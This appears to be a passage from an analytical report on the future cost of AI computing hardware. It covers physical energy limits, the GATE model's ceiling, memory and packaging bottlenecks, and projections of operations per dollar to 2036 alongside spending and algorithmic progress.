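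Independent forecasts of transistor cost differ. In New Electronics' *A question of scale*, Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, forecasts that wafers will cost 13% more at each node and transistors 32% less. For both to be true, transistor density would have to rise by 66% per node, several times the increase TSMC offers. A forecast to 2034 on SemiWiki shows only modest savings, with the cost of a logic transistor rising at TSMC's 2nm node and again at the first node with stacked transistors.

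### How much room physics leaves

Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives this minimum as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a four-bit operation switches 30 transistors and each switch erases one bit, the limit allows about 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Nvidia's B300 performs about 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule at its rated power of 1,400 watts, so it uses about a million times the minimum energy per operation.

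Ordinary transistors cannot get close to that limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far they could go. (CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all processors use.) They divide the energy of an operation into two parts:

*energy per switch × number of switches + wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²*

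The first part, the switching energy, is larger than the Landauer limit because a transistor needs 10 to 100 times that minimum to hold a bit reliably. Ho and colleagues also allow for 30 switches per four-bit operation in a bare multiplier, and up to 3,000 when the circuits that control it are included. The second part is the energy to charge the wires. With the middle value of every range, switching and wiring each take about half of the total.

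Drawing values at random from all the ranges gives a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a four-bit one, this limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Much of that room depends on transistors that appear on no current roadmap. The most optimistic case assumes a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres, but Ho and colleagues cite an IRDS projection of 38 nanometres in 2037, and imec's plan has 39 in 2038. The IRDS also projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no fall in wire capacitance. With these three values, and 300 switches and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives only about 11 times the efficiency of the H100.

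Lowering the voltage offers the largest potential energy saving. Markov puts the practical minimum at about 0.2 volts, and going from 0.7 volts to that minimum would cut wiring energy twelvefold. But circuits run slowly at such low voltages, so a buyer would need more chips for the same work, and the lowest energy per operation would not mean the lowest cost. Shrinking the transistor further doesn't solve this. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the channel is shorter than about 5 nanometres, electrons tunnel through it even when the transistor is off.

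These limits apply to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues leave out analogue and optical computing, and also reversible circuits, which recover energy instead of releasing it as heat.

### The ceiling in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, turns the energy limit into a limit on cost. It starts from an H100 that costs about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. One dollar of hardware therefore provides about 10¹⁸ operations a year. The model's ceiling is 10²³, a hundred thousand times higher, and the derivation has three steps:

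- **Efficiency.** The model takes Ho and colleagues' limit, rounded to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.
- **Electricity price.** It assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to one cent. A dollar then buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which the model rounds down to 10²⁴.
- **Lifetime.** It spreads these over ten years, which gives 10²³ operations a year per dollar.

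The starting value of this range is for 16-bit operations and includes only the cost of hardware, while the ceiling is for four-bit operations and includes only the cost of electricity. In 16-bit operations, the ceiling would be about 10²², or about 10²¹ if electricity stayed at 10 cents.

Epoch AI acknowledges some of this uncertainty. It doubts that maximising energy efficiency and minimising the electricity price separately gives the true maximum number of operations per dollar, and it notes that other bottlenecks might come first. It therefore allows a range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ for that maximum.

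The physical ceiling assumed in the model hardly affects a ten-year forecast. Growth slows as hardware approaches the ceiling, with the growth rate proportional to the fraction of the logarithmic distance that remains. If the underlying rate stays at the model's initial 27.5% a year, hardware improves 11.5-fold in ten years with a ceiling of 10²³ and 9.7-fold with a ceiling a hundred times lower, at 10²¹.

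### What may bind first

Electricity, memory and packaging are likely to slow progress long before the ceiling does.

**Electricity** is now a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of power for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of its price in 2023. But electricity's share grows if chip prices fall faster than energy per operation. In the earlier calculation for the B200, 10¹⁸ operations cost 91 cents, including 3.5 cents for electricity. The IRDS projected that energy per operation would fall by only 11% per node. At that rate, with a new node every two and a half years, a 54-fold fall in every other cost over ten years would reduce the total only 24-fold, and electricity would make up more than half of what remained.

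This is a pessimistic case, because better chip designs also save energy. But inefficient chips raise other costs, since they need more cooling and power equipment. If a data centre cannot get a larger grid connection, efficiency determines how much computing it can do.

Memory has the worst record. If memory bandwidth per dollar kept growing at its past rate of 7.8% a year, it would rise only 2.1-fold by 2036, which would limit the savings on any job that spends much of its time waiting for memory.

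imec's roadmap addresses this problem directly. It plans to put fast memory in the interposer, the layer of silicon that connects the processor to its memory stacks. The bandwidth of this memory would rise 200-fold between 2028 and 2041, from 0.01 to 2 terabytes a second per square millimetre, and memory density would rise 7.5-fold between 2026 and 2041. This would help programs that reuse a limited amount of data. A large model would still have to keep most of its parameters in ordinary stacked memory, and the targets are per square millimetre, not per dollar.

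**Packaging** lets manufacturers combine more silicon than fits on one die, but the risk of failure grows with every part, as it does in stacked memory. If a package has four processor dies and sixteen memory stacks, and each has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only 82% of packages work. Stacking also traps heat. The IRDS projected in 2020 that processors would have a nominal clock speed of 2.9 GHz in 2034, but could average only 0.8 GHz if the power per unit area stayed constant. Extra layers of transistors may therefore be idle or run slowly much of the time.

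### Four projections to 2036

The next table, in constant 2026 dollars, starts from the full cost of 91 cents per 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations. This includes the server, the building and electricity, and the table assumes that all these costs fall at the same rate. For comparison, 10³⁰ operations would cost about $910 billion in 2026.

| Growth per year in operations per dollar | Gain by 2036 | Cost of 10¹⁸ operations in 2036 | Cost of 10³⁰ operations in 2036 | Gain by 2041 |
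|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6-fold | 35 cents | $350 billion | 4-fold |
| 31% | 15-fold | 6.1 cents | $61 billion | 57-fold |
| 41% | 31-fold | 2.9 cents | $29 billion | 170-fold |
| 49% | 54-fold | 1.7 cents | $17 billion | 400-fold |

**At 10% a year**, only general scaling continues. This would require imec's density targets to be met on time and a square millimetre of finished silicon to cost no more than it does today. Dally also estimates 10% a year from better transistors, but he measured performance per watt rather than cost, so the two figures don't confirm each other. The rate could be lower if wafer prices rise as fast as density, as Bajarin expects, because general scaling would then not reduce costs.

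**At 31%**, better transistors combine with nearly all the remaining known gains from specialisation. Developers would have to make one-bit numbers and much sparser networks work, and chip makers would have to pass the savings on to buyers. A program that must use 16-bit numbers would gain much less from these changes.

**At 41%** a year, the 16-bit trend of 2007 to 2025 continues and gives a 31-fold gain in ten years. Without the one-off jump of 2016 and 2017, growth was about 24% a year, close to the 27% between the V100 and the B200. Growth of 24% gives 8.5-fold in ten years, so reaching 31-fold would require a further three- to fourfold gain from something new.

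**At 49% a year**, the rate of 2023 to 2025 would continue for another decade. Those years included the arrival of Blackwell and a gain from four-bit arithmetic. Even if lower margins halved Nvidia's prices, chips would still have to improve by 39% a year. The costs of servers, buildings and electricity would also have to fall to keep pace.

The evidence best supports a rate of 24% to 31% a year, or a gain of roughly 8- to 15-fold by 2036. The lower rate is what 16-bit chips achieved without their one large jump, and the upper rate would require most of the improvements engineers can already describe. A tenfold gain is a reasonable central estimate, although a statistical band based on past forecast errors would run from about no gain to about a hundredfold gain.

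The 15-year figures are much less certain. The 10% and 49% projections differ by a factor of almost 100 in 2041, compared with 21 in 2036. Most of the known specialisation gains would also be used up by 2041, so a forecaster who uses 31% for the first ten years should probably use a lower rate for the next five.

### Hardware beside spending and algorithms

AI developers can do more each year because hardware gets cheaper, they spend more, and they find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. GATE cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. Spending has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433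 million in the whole of 2023.

If each year spending triples, algorithms improve 1.7-fold and hardware 1.31-fold, the combined gain is 3 × 1.7 × 1.31, or 6.7-fold a year. Hardware accounts for about 14% of that on a logarithmic scale. Its share falls to 6% if hardware improves by 10% a year and rises to 20% if it improves by 49%.

Spending cannot keep growing at this pace for long. Anthropic is spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year, and four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to $10 trillion, almost a tenth of the world's annual output. Once spending growth slows, hardware improvements have a larger effect on when AI reaches a given level. Suppose a forecaster expects some level of AI in ten years, assuming hardware improves by 10% a year. If hardware improved by 49% a year instead, that level would arrive a year and a half sooner with spending still tripling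 every year, or three years sooner with spending growing by only 10% a year.

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the price of an operation. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At 31% annual growth, hardware would supply about a tenth of that fall on a logarithmic scale, so ten years of hardware progress would equal little more than one year of the overall decline. The rest comes from better algorithms, smaller models, more efficient software, changes in what companies charge and other sources.

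The estimated fall in cost varies widely with the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. These figures describe levels of performance that models have already reached, so they don't show what it will cost to train or run the best model of 2036, which may use far more operations than today's.

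An AI forecast should therefore keep the three factors separate and use a range of rates for hardware instead of a single rate. It should also state the number format. If developers move from 16-bit to four-bit numbers, a forecaster can count the gain as better hardware or as a better algorithm, but not as both. The 13-fold figure already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by a hardware trend would count the same progress twice.

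The timing also differs, because GATE applies a better algorithm to every chip already in use, while a better chip helps only those who buy it. If a company bought equal amounts of hardware in each of the past four years and prices fell 24% a year, its average cost per operation would be well above that of the newest chips. GATE also makes computing more expensive when the industry expands quickly, because factories take years to build. The 2026 shortage raised costs in this way, but a forecast that combines rapid growth in spending with a smooth fall in hardware prices omits this effect.
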